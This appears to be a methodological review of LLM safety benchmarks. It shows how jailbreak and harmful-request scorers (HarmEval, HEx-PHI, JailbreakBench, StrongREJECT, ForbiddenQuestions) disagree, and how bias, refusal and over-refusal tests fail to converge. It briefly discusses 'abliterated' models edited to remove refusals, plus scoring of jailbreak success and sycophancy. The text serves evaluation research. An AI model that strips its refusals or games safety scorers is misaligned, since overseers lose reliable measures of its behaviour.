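Two judges can apply their rubrics correctly and still disagree about a reply if the rubrics define harm differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined how much these definitions matter by exchanging prompts and scorers among five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies.

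Each of the five benchmarks supplied a prompt set and a scorer. Thirteen open models each answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded every answer. This gives 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, five of which pair a scorer with its own prompts. Because the scorers graded the same answers, a difference between two scorers on the same prompts comes from the scoring, not from variation in the models' answers.

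Four of the models are general-purpose: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen3-8B. Three are "abliterated", meaning someone has edited them to remove their tendency to refuse. The other six are popular fine-tuned models, some specialised in finance or medicine.

### What each scorer counts as unsafe

| Scorer | What the judge decides | Judge model in the study |
|---|---|---|
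| HarmEval | Whether the text raises ethical concerns (yes or no) | GPT-4o-mini |
| HEx-PHI | How harmful the reply is under a usage policy (1 to 5) | GPT-4o-mini |
| StrongREJECT | Whether the reply refuses, and how specific and convincing it is | GPT-4o-mini |
| JailbreakBench | Whether the reply gives specific harmful details (safe or unsafe) | Llama-3-70B |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Whether the reply answers the question (yes or no) | ChatGLM2-6B |

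HarmEval comes from *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024). Its instruction to the judge contains no policy or list of harms, which leaves the judge without a definition of an ethical concern. The HEx-PHI judge receives the usage policy, the request, the reply and a rubric. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which introduced HEx-PHI, counted only a score of 5 towards its harmfulness rate, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell also counted 4. The lower threshold probably made little difference on HEx-PHI's own prompts, where most scores were near one end of the scale or the other.

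*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) sets the strictest standard of evidence. A reply counts as unsafe only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request and gives specific details. If the request is harmless, the reply counts as safe whatever it contains. Chao and colleagues chose their judge partly because it seldom flagged harmless replies, and accepted that it might understate how often jailbreaks succeed.

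StrongREJECT measures how useful a reply would be to someone with bad intentions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, defined its score as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and a program rescales the ratings to a 0–1 scale. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The formula has no term for harm because Souly and colleagues included only prompts that major providers prohibit and that those providers' models refuse.

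The ForbiddenQuestions judge classifies replies only by whether they answer the question. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, intended this criterion to exclude general descriptions, such as an explanation of what a botnet is without the steps for building one. The instruction does not mention this distinction, so the judge has to learn it from labelled examples.

Most of these scorers agreed well with people in their developers' own tests. HarmEval's original judge, GPT-4, matched human verdicts more than 93% of the time, compared with 91% for JailbreakBench's judge and 90% for ForbiddenQuestions'. StrongREJECT's ranking of jailbreak methods correlated at 0.85 with a human ranking. But each team asked people to apply its own definition, so these results do not imply that the scorers agree with each other. Souly and colleagues tested the HEx-PHI judge against raters who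 assessed how fully a jailbreak had succeeded, and the judge's ranking of jailbreak methods correlated with the raters' ranking at only 0.16.

### The same replies under five scorers

The ForbiddenQuestions prompts show the effect of these definitions most clearly:

| Scorer | Unsafe on its own prompts | Unsafe on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% | 45% |
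| HarmEval | 57% | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Average score 2.5 out of 5 | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 20% | 12% |

The right-hand column covers the same replies from the same 13 models. The scorers at the top and bottom use different judge models as well as different rules, so the 85-point range between them has more than one cause. The three in the middle all use GPT-4o-mini, so their 16-point range must come from the instructions, the scale and the threshold.

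A scorer's severity also depends on the prompts. StrongREJECT's average score was more than twice as high on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts as on its own prompts, while HarmEval's was more than a third lower. An evaluator therefore can't convert one scorer's results into another's by adding or subtracting a constant.

Many of the ForbiddenQuestions prompts are harmless by ordinary standards, which explains much of this pattern. One is about how to structure a will to reduce inheritance tax. If a model replies with clear, detailed advice, the reply is unsafe by the ForbiddenQuestions rule because it answers the question. It also gets close to the maximum StrongREJECT score because it is specific and convincing. Under JailbreakBench it is safe because the request is not harmful, and HarmEval's judge would probably find no ethical concern. The HEx-PHI verdict could be safe or unsafe, because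 that benchmark treats tailored financial advice as a prohibited use.

No one using StrongREJECT as intended would score advice about wills with it. Souly and colleagues themselves criticised the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, one of which asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without giving any symptoms. The 45% is therefore weak evidence about StrongREJECT as published. Twenty of the 25 combinations pair a scorer with another benchmark's prompts, so the crossed design may exaggerate how much the scorers would disagree on prompts that suit them all.

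The 97% figure probably reflects a broken judge rather than a broad definition. Even if the other 12 models had failed on every prompt, the thirteenth would have failed on 66% of them. The prompts include questions about making poison and building malware, and the most cautious model is unlikely to have answered so many. In 2023, Shen and colleagues reported average answer rates of 41% to 60% for five of their six models when they asked the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak.

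The earlier validation data suggest that missing labelled examples may have caused the problem. Without examples, the judge found 98.7% of the real answers in a human-labelled sample, but only 60% of the replies it flagged were real answers. Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that it flagged about 97% of all replies. With 15 examples it flagged about 62%, close to the true share of real answers. However, Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe their version as using examples, so missing examples are not an established cause. Their explanation is that the judge no longer distinguishes between the outputs of current models.

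### Scorers and prompts as sources of variation

Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer but not the prompts, and when they changed the prompts but not the scorer. The median standard deviation was 0.155 (about 16 percentage points) for changes of scorer and 0.099 (about 10 points) for changes of prompts.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer does not seem to have produced this difference. The average spread across scorers on the JailbreakBench prompts was only 0.108, but the spread across five scorers would have been well over 0.2 if one had flagged nearly everything and another 20%. The published values must therefore cover only the other four scorers.

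The evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is weak. Changing the scorer had the larger effect in 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin would land heads at least 8 times in 13 about 29% of the time. The paper's test, which also accounts for the size of the differences, gives p = 0.05. But it only tests whether scorers have the larger effect, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The models are also not fully independent, since several are modified versions of others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. The gap was largest for the abliterated and specialised models and smaller for the four general-purpose ones.

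The comparison also mixes uniform shifts in severity, which are not method variance, with changes in the models' order. The 0.155 therefore estimates how much scores change but does not show how much the scorer affects comparisons between models.

JailbreakBench was the most stable scorer across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. HEx-PHI had 0.090, HarmEval 0.139 and StrongREJECT 0.142. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the difference to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. This may be right, but a scorer that seldom flags anything also has less room to vary. A low standard deviation is not evidence of accuracy, since a scorer that called every reply safe would have a standard deviation of zero.

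Agreement between scorers also varied by prompt set. It was best on replies to the StrongREJECT prompts (0.107) and worst on replies to the HarmEval prompts (0.197). The way the developers selected prompts may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues kept questions with verifiable answers that a person with internet access could work out within an hour. Banerjee and colleagues kept questions that an automatic toxicity tool scored at 0.7 or higher, which selects for offensive wording rather than for a clear line between safe and harmful answers. Models may also refuse the StrongREJECT prompts more often, which would raise agreement because nearly any scorer will rate a plain refusal as safe.

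### Which models change places

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) in each combination of prompts and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Ranking removes shifts that are the same for every model.

| Model | Type | Range of ranks | Standard deviation of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | General-purpose | 11 to 13 | At most 0.78 |
| Two abliterated models | Refusals removed | 1 to 4 | At most 0.78 |
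| Llama-Finance-8B | Specialised | Spans 6 positions | 1.7 |
| Meditron3 | Specialised | Spans 6 positions | 2.3 |
| WiroAI-Finance | Specialised | Spans 9 positions | 2.6 |

Any of the benchmarks can therefore distinguish Gemma from a model with its refusals removed. The order in the middle is much less certain. The seven models in the middle had average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5, with standard deviations from 1.3 to 2.6. If seven models exchanged seven places at random, the standard deviation would be 2.0. The average ranks differed, so the order was not completely random, but a single benchmark would be poor evidence that one of these models was safer than another.

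Part of this instability comes from the prompts. Legal, financial and health advice make up three of the 13 ForbiddenQuestions categories, while StrongREJECT has no category for advice. A finance or medical model that readily gives advice could look worse on ForbiddenQuestions for that reason alone. Sampling error also contributes. JailbreakBench has 100 prompts, so an unsafe rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and models with similar rates can swap ranks by chance. The published ranks do not separate these causes from the effect of the scorer.

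### Agreement on particular harms

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's framework, treating types of harm as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each harm, the convergent correlation is the average rank correlation between benchmarks that include it. The same-method correlation is the average rank correlation between that harm and the other harms in the same benchmark.

| Harm | Convergent | Same-method | Difference |
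|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
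| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Four harms pass the comparison and six fail, but the division between passing and failing in the first seven rows means little. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the differences in those rows are all smaller than 0.03. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but every pair uses the same 13 models.

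The harms also seem closely related, which makes the comparison hard to pass. Under the earlier equation for one score, if every harm had the same weights, the two fraud values would imply a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.97 between models' levels on fraud and on other harms. These results don't show that tests of fraud are valid and tests of malware are not.

In the last three rows, the convergent correlations are about half the same-method correlations or less. A single correlation of 0.29 has a wide interval, from about −0.31 to 0.73, but the gap between convergent and same-method correlations is more than ten times as large as in any of the first seven rows.

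Random error alone is not a sufficient explanation. The privacy scores correlate at 0.685 with other harms in the same benchmark, so at least 47% of their variance must be systematic. Two equally reliable tests of the same trait should then correlate at about 0.47 or more.

A rough calculation suggests that privacy scores from different benchmarks have nothing in common beyond the general safety of the models. If general safety were the only link, privacy scores from two benchmarks should correlate at about 0.685 × 0.8 × 0.685 = 0.38. Here 0.685 is the correlation between privacy and the other harms within each benchmark, and 0.8 is the approximate agreement between benchmarks on the more concrete harms. The same calculation gives 0.46 for political campaigning and 0.41 for hate. All three observed values are slightly lower. The proper check would be Campbell and Fiske's control correlation,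 between different harms in different benchmarks, but the paper does not include it.

### Why privacy and politics divide the scorers

The prompts that caused the most disagreement give some idea of the reasons. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read them and found four recurring patterns:

- **Explanations of a harmful mechanism**, such as how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers count any substantive explanation as unsafe, while others require usable steps.
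- **Hypothetical situations**, such as how someone might react to the secret collection of their travel history. Scorers differ on whether ethical reflection about the situation is unsafe.
- **First-person requests**, such as how "I could" get personal details by telephone. The user's apparent intention is harmful, but the reply may be too vague to help.
- **Sensitive topics**, such as race, politics and privacy. Models often refuse and then explain the issue, and a broad rubric may flag the explanation.

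Privacy appears in all four patterns. A request about fraud usually has an obviously harmful goal, so the scorer only has to judge whether the reply helps. With privacy, information about cameras or data breaches could help either a stalker or someone trying to avoid one.

These disagreements can change the order of models. In a hypothetical example, one model refuses all ten privacy requests but adds a long discussion to six of its refusals. A second model refuses seven briefly and gives usable steps for the other three. A scorer that flags every discussion would count six failures for the first model and three for the second. A scorer that flags only usable steps would count none for the first and three for the second. The two scorers would disagree about which model is safer even though each applied its rule correctly.

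The four patterns are an interpretation based on selected prompts. The paper does not count how often each occurred or test whether removing such prompts would raise the correlations.

Providers' policies restricted political campaigning, but writing a campaign email is not harmful in any ordinary sense, and most models will do it. In the tests by Shen and colleagues without jailbreaks, six models answered 80% to 100% of the political questions, compared with 1% to 88% of the questions about fraud. The rank correlation between the two categories, calculated from their published rates, was only 0.14. Dolly answered the most fraud questions but had the second-lowest answer rate on politics. Six models are thin evidence, but these results suggest that a political score may partly measure how readily a model does ordinary writing tasks.

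### When the method includes the prompts

Each "method" in this matrix is a whole benchmark, so two benchmarks' privacy scores come from different prompts as well as different scorers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched the categories by their labels. A low convergent correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a scoring problem than it would be if the benchmarks differed only in how they scored replies.

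The benchmarks' category labels cover different content. JailbreakBench's privacy category includes writing a phishing email, which another benchmark could reasonably classify as fraud. In ForbiddenQuestions, privacy also covers facial recognition and classifying people by protected characteristics. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) lists hate, harassment and violence as a single HEx-PHI category, while StrongREJECT has a separate category for violence. A model that protects personal data but writes phishing emails could therefore get different privacy scores from two accurate benchmarks.

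The correlations also come from different sets of benchmarks. StrongREJECT has no category for privacy, and neither StrongREJECT nor JailbreakBench has one for political campaigning. The political campaigning result can therefore use at most three of the five benchmarks, which form three pairs. JailbreakBench has only ten prompts per category, which leaves many ties among the 13 models.

Other overlaps also raise the correlations. Souly and colleagues took about 10% of their prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset and another 10% from AdvBench. AdvBench also supplied 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts. Three of the scorers use the same judge model. Some of the agreement on fraud or malware may come from these common sources.

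The study therefore supports the conclusion that one benchmark's privacy score can't be substituted for another's, but not that the benchmarks fail to measure privacy. The scores may differ because the scorers disagree or because the prompts test different things. The crossed data could help separate these explanations, since several scorers graded the same replies to each set of privacy prompts. If the scorers' rankings agreed on the same prompts, the difference in prompt content would be the more likely cause. The published matrix does not include that comparison.

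### Models with their refusals removed

The choice of models probably raised many of the correlations. An abliterated model complies with requests about fraud, malware and physical harm alike, so it will rank near the unsafe end on nearly every test. Gemma tends to refuse all of these requests, so it will rank near the safe end. Including such models raises the correlations between different harms as well as between benchmarks.

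A few models with stable ranks can raise a rank correlation considerably. Suppose two tests rank the same model first and the same two models last, and order the other ten independently at random. The expected correlation across all 13 is still 0.55. If six models keep the same places and the other seven are ordered at random, it is 0.85, about the same as the highest convergent correlation in the study, where six models did have very stable ranks. A correlation of 0.85 can therefore occur even when the tests agree little about the models in the middle, which an evaluator would most need help comparing.

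Khan and Hadfield-Menell do not report the correlations without the abliterated models, so the size of those models' effect is unknown. Removing them would probably lower the correlations in both columns of the matrix. It could also make the same-method comparison easier to pass if the remaining models differed more from one harm to another.

The abliterated models do not explain the low agreement on privacy. If they and Gemma had kept the same ranks in every benchmark, the convergent correlation should have been at least about 0.55, unless the benchmarks tended to rank the other models in opposite orders. It was 0.29, which suggests that some benchmarks did not consistently rank the models without refusals as the least safe. That could happen if most models answer the prompts anyway, or if the scorer also flagged the explanations that more cautious models add to their refusals.

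## Fifty-six benchmarks compared by concept and by score format

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five benchmarks that all test how models handle harmful requests. Desai and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks on topics from arithmetic to racial bias. They ran the benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families, including very small open models and large commercial ones.

In this comparison, each combination of a dataset and a scoring rule counts as one benchmark, so a single dataset can supply several. SG-Bench, for example, supplies a jailbreak test, a multiple-choice test and a test of labelling replies as safe or unsafe.

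Benchmark builders describe their aims in different ways, so the researchers gave each benchmark an "assigned concept". They copied a short description from the paper that introduced the benchmark, then grouped descriptions that seemed to mean the same thing. For example, the Aegis paper describes a "content safety dataset", and the SG-Bench paper describes its labelling task as a test of "safety discrimination capabilities". The researchers assigned both the concept "safety detection". For benchmarks in HELM, they used HELM's own categories where possible.

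Desai and colleagues left out eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. On four of them, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. The other four seemed to measure whether a model used the expected answer format. In bAbI, a test of simple deduction, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north". As a result, 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

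The researchers found these formatting problems by checking their results against HELM's for three models. The check covered eight tests with short written answers, all of them capability tests. Similar faults in the safety tests could have gone unnoticed and lowered their agreement. By the paper's lists, 17 capability tests and 31 safety tests remained:

| Assigned concept | Benchmarks | Examples |
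|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8 | GSM8K (arithmetic problems), LSAT (law school admission test) |
| Knowledge | 5 | MMLU, TruthfulQA |
| Comprehension | 2 | NarrativeQA, RAFT |
| Summarisation | 2 | XSum, CNN/DailyMail |
| Refusal | 10 | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench |
| Bias | 8 | BBQ accuracy, BBQ bias score |
| Over-refusal | 3 | XSTest, OR-Bench (harmless requests) |
| Safety detection | 3 | Aegis, Civil Comments |
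| Unsafe behaviour | 3 | WMDP, a sycophancy test |
| Ethics | 2 | ETHICS, MoralChoice |
| Privacy | 2 | ConfAIde, PersonalInfoLeak |

### Adapting the matrix

Campbell and Fiske's design requires measuring every trait by every method. Existing benchmarks lack most of these combinations because each builder chose one format that suited one concept. For example, nearly all the refusal tests have a judge grade free text, but none of the reasoning tests do.

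Desai and colleagues therefore compared average correlations. They ranked the models on each benchmark, calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks, and checked whether the average was higher for pairs with the same assigned concept than for pairs with different concepts. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole model families, since related models tend to behave alike.

This test is looser than the original. Some pairs with different concepts share a format and scorer, and some share neither, so their average mixes same-method and control correlations. The researchers looked for method effects separately in two smaller groups of benchmarks.

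### Agreement within each concept

The average correlation between safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept was 0.29 lower than that between capability benchmarks. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

Some of this disagreement arises because the tests define bias differently. One rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context justifies it. In another, DecodingTrust-Fair, the model predicts from a list of attributes, including race and gender, whether someone earns more than $50,000, and loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. A model's tendency to treat groups differently could therefore raise its score on the first test and lower it on the second. Desai and colleagues say that weak correlations among safety tests are not evidence of poor construction, since many safety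 concepts may have several dimensions.

The set-up may have contributed too. According to the paper's list of prompts, the tests that reward treating groups differently used an instruction to ignore all protected characteristics, which discourages that behaviour.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarisation, reasoning tests correlated as strongly with tests of knowledge or comprehension as with each other. The tests converge well, but their labels do not distinguish separate abilities.

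The researchers checked these findings on individual answers, using the 37 benchmarks that score each item as right or wrong. They used the item response model described earlier, simplified so that every item has the same discrimination. For each pair of benchmarks, the check works as follows:

1. Pool the answers to both benchmarks and hide 20% of them.
2. Fit one version that gives each model a single latent level, θ, for both benchmarks, and another that gives it a separate θ for each.
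3. Use both versions to predict the hidden answers, and measure how well each separates passes from failures. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a random pass gets a higher predicted probability than a random failure.
4. Subtract the AUC of the shared version from that of the separate version. A difference near zero means that one latent trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
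|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept, average | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept, average | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

This agrees with the rank correlations, but the differences are small. Even for safety tests, separate traits improved the AUC by only about 0.03. The published intervals are narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for the safety average) because they come from resampling the items, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

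### Bias scores follow the benchmark

Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race, which allows something close to Campbell and Fiske's comparison. If these scores measure gender bias and racial bias, a model's gender score on BBQ should agree better with its gender score on DecodingTrust than with its race score on BBQ.

Desai and colleagues instead found that scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar scores into larger clusters, also sorted the scores by benchmark.

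Since no correlation can exceed 1, a gap this large means that the average correlation between different benchmarks for the same group was at most 0.28. In the earlier equation for one score, the gap equals μ² − λ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two traits. Because λ²(1 − r) cannot be negative, μ² must be at least 0.72. On these assumptions, at least 72% of the variance in a gender or race score comes from the benchmark rather than the group it targets.

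"The benchmark" here includes the builder's idea of bias as well as the format and scorer. BBQ tests whether a model guesses from stereotypes, while Discrim-Eval tests decisions such as whether to approve a loan. A model might avoid stereotyped guesses about both race and gender and still make unequal decisions. Scores would then cluster by benchmark because guessing and deciding are different traits. The result is strong evidence against treating "gender bias" as one property that any of these tests can measure, but much weaker evidence that response format or scoring causes the disagreement.

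In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models ten tests of the same concept, gender bias about occupations. On BBQ and one other test, the models nearly always gave the neutral answer, so those tests could not rank them. The rankings from the other eight tests agreed no more than chance would predict. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12.

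Most of these tests were too noisy to rank such similar models. The most reliable test scored only 0.57 for reliability, estimated by comparing two halves of its items. Adding six weaker models raised the reliability of one persona-writing test from 0.39 to 0.71, while agreement between tests stayed at chance level. Guey and colleagues therefore think that the tests measure different things. The evidence is thin, because the reliability of two other tests rose only to 0.22 and 0.13, and the weaker models were not run on the two most reliable tests.

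The direction of the bias is clearer evidence that the type of task matters. On a scale where positive scores favour men or follow the stereotype, the averages were −0.37 when models chose between equal job candidates and −0.38 when they agreed or disagreed with statements. They were +0.57 when models wrote personas and +0.27 when they worked out whom a pronoun referred to. An auditor could report a bias towards women or towards men depending on the test. The pattern did not extend to age, where models favoured younger candidates in the hiring test but leaned towards older people in the agreement test.

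### Earlier disagreement among bias metrics

Fairness researchers encountered this problem before chat models existed. They distinguished intrinsic metrics, which measure bias in a model's internal representation of words, from extrinsic metrics, which measure bias in its performance on a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found positive correlations between the two only in very restricted settings. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds across 19 language models and found that they did not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for noise and mismatched definitions.

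*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic metric that had correlated strongly with extrinsic metrics when both used the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic metric used a different dataset. The earlier correlation had depended on the shared dataset, so it was a method effect in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) found that mismatched target words can also weaken the correlation between metrics. When the intrinsic metric used words taken from the extrinsic test, it correlated moderately to highly with bias in a pronoun task but still barely correlated with bias in hate speech detection.

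Metrics based on a model's written output have not agreed much better. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender bias with bias in bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. The standard tests identified the least biased of seven models no more often than chance. The three realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so realism alone does not produce agreement.

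In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models for bias about nationality. Llama-3.1-8B came last on BBQ accuracy but second when a language model judge graded its replies to loaded questions. On BBQ, the model often replied "not answerable" when the passage contained the answer, which BBQ counts as an error. The judge was a larger Llama model, so a preference for its own family may also have raised Llama-3.1-8B's rank in the judged test.

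### Score format and the partial Mantel test

In their second method test, Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks agree more when they share a score format than when they share a concept. They used the 20 benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts has tests in more than one format. SG-Bench's multiple-choice test, which they had assigned to refusal, clustered with other multiple-choice tests, while the judge-scored refusal tests mostly formed their own group.

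A regression then estimates the two effects together. The 20 benchmarks form 190 pairs. For each pair, the regression predicts the correlation between the two rankings from whether the benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a format. Each benchmark appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual benchmark can affect 19 correlations. An ordinary significance test would wrongly treat the pairs as independent.

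The Mantel test allows for this by shuffling benchmarks instead of pairs. It randomly reorders the benchmarks in one table of pairs, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the result. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as large as the real one. The partial version tests the relationship with format while adjusting for concept, and the relationship with concept while adjusting for format.

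| Formats compared | Format coefficient | Concept coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match and judge | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
| Judge and everything else | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the 0.526 means that the correlation between two benchmarks is about 0.53 higher when both or neither use a judge than when only one does, after allowing for concept. The p-value of 0.998 presumably comes from a test for a positive effect only, so it is no evidence that sharing a concept raises agreement. Desai and colleagues conclude that shared use of a judge predicts similarity better than a shared concept does.

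The p-values may be too low. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. At a nominal 5% level, the Mantel tests found a false relationship in 25% to 40% of cases when this spatial pattern was strongest, and adjusting for distance barely helped. Shuffling breaks up the clusters in the data, so the shuffled results vary too little. Benchmarks are clustered too. For example, five of the nine judge-scored refusal tests share a judge, and two of those five use the same dataset in different languages.

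### Overlap between concept and format

A more serious problem is that concept and format are almost the same thing in this group of benchmarks. The published lists give this breakdown:

| Concept | Scored by a judge | Scored in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 8 |
| Comprehension | 0 | 2 |

The only exception is SG-Bench's multiple-choice test. If the researchers had divided the benchmarks into refusal tests and capability tests instead of judge-scored tests and others, the coding would have changed for only 19 of the 190 pairs, the ones that include this test. The large format coefficient could therefore mean that refusal tests resemble each other and capability tests resemble each other, whether or not a judge scores them.

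The classification of the only refusal test not scored by a judge, SG-Bench's multiple-choice test, is debatable. Desai and colleagues assigned it to refusal but assigned SG-Bench's labelling test to safety detection, though in both tests a model assesses replies that someone else has supplied. If they had assigned both to safety detection, every refusal test in the analysis would have been judge-scored.

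The overlap also explains why the concept coefficient changes so much between the two rows of the regression table. Four of the eight reasoning tests are multiple choice and four require a short written answer, so there are 16 pairs with the same concept but different formats. When the regression uses three formats, any agreement in these pairs can be attributed only to concept, but when it uses two, all eight tests count as having the same format and the agreement can be attributed to format instead.

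General ability could produce the same clusters. Suppose each capability test correlates at 0.8 with a model's general ability, and each refusal test at 0.1. If nothing else links them, two capability tests will correlate at 0.64, and a capability test and a refusal test at 0.08. Refusal tests could still correlate with each other because they all measure refusal. The regression would then find a large "format" effect even if the judges had no influence. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability, and suggest doing so by first subtracting the main dimension that all the benchmarks share.

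SG-Bench's multiple-choice test correlated at 0.50 with the LSAT, which is also multiple choice, and at 0.51 with a synthetic reasoning test that requires written answers. If the shared format were the main reason for these correlations, the one with the LSAT should be clearly higher. Ability seems to be the better explanation, though two correlations are too few to be sure. In the item-level check, separate traits also fitted both pairs better than a shared one, with gains of 0.030 and 0.035.

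Desai and colleagues tested whether the format result depended on their choice of judge. They rescored four of the datasets with Llama-3.3-70B in place of Qwen3-30B, and the gap between the format and concept coefficients stayed at 0.58. But this replaced one shared judge with another. Testing whether sharing a judge raises the correlations would require using different judges for different benchmarks. The gap also appeared both in models released before October 2024 (0.43) and in later ones (0.84). Concept and format overlap equally in both groups, so this shows that the clusters are stable but not what causes them.

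### Why BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning

Desai and colleagues also tested whether some benchmarks had the wrong label. Their relabelling statistic is the average size of a benchmark's correlations with tests of a proposed concept, minus the average size of its correlations with other tests of its assigned concept. A positive value favours the new label. For BBQ accuracy, which is assigned to bias, the statistic was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) with reasoning as the proposed concept. The other bias tests include BBQ's own bias score, and because that score is calculated from the same answers, including it should have favoured the old label.

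The researchers had a reason to suspect BBQ in advance. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports a factor analysis of 27 tasks on 29 older models, in which BBQ had a loading of about 1 on a reasoning factor. The other factors were comprehension and language modelling. Desai and colleagues describe BBQ as loading more strongly on reasoning than on a bias factor, but the 2023 analysis had no bias factor.

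BBQ's scoring accounts for part of the link. Half of the questions come with a passage that contains the answer, so they partly test reading. On the ambiguous half, accuracy counts every answer except "unknown" as an error, whether or not it follows a stereotype. The bias score takes the direction into account. *PakBBQ* (2025), a version of the benchmark adapted for Pakistan, gives the formula for ambiguous questions as

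bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1)

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that reasons poorly from one that relies on stereotypes. Suppose two models each answer 100 ambiguous questions and choose "unknown", the correct answer, 60 times. Of the other 40 answers, the first model gives 20 that follow stereotypes and 20 that go against them, while the second follows the stereotype all 40 times. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their bias scores are 0 and 0.4.

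*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability. The correlation was 0.77 for the half of BBQ with clear answers and −0.37 for the ambiguous half. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both halves, so the questions with clear answers may account for most of the link to reasoning. This is uncertain, because the best and median models in their sample hardly differed on the clear questions about gender and race. Any effect there would have to come mainly from the weaker models.

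BBQ accuracy seems to depend more on general ability than scores on most bias tests do, but the evidence doesn't show that it depends on reasoning in particular. The capability tests all correlate with each other, so any benchmark that depends on general ability will correlate with the reasoning tests.

Desai and colleagues looked at 11 commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three reported BBQ accuracy, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported no other bias benchmark. A developer could raise BBQ accuracy by training a more capable model, without making it rely less on stereotypes.

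DecodingTrust-Fair had a similar relabelling statistic, 0.14 in favour of knowledge over bias. The correlation with knowledge was negative, probably because a model that has learned about real income differences predicts larger gaps between groups. The researchers chose this hypothesis after seeing the strong correlation in the same data, so its p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence.

### Over-refusal keeps its label

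OR-Bench, one of the three tests that reward a model for answering harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with the other two than with capability tests. Its relabelling statistics for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension ranged from −0.62 to −0.52. So unlike BBQ accuracy, it does not seem to be a relabelled capability test.

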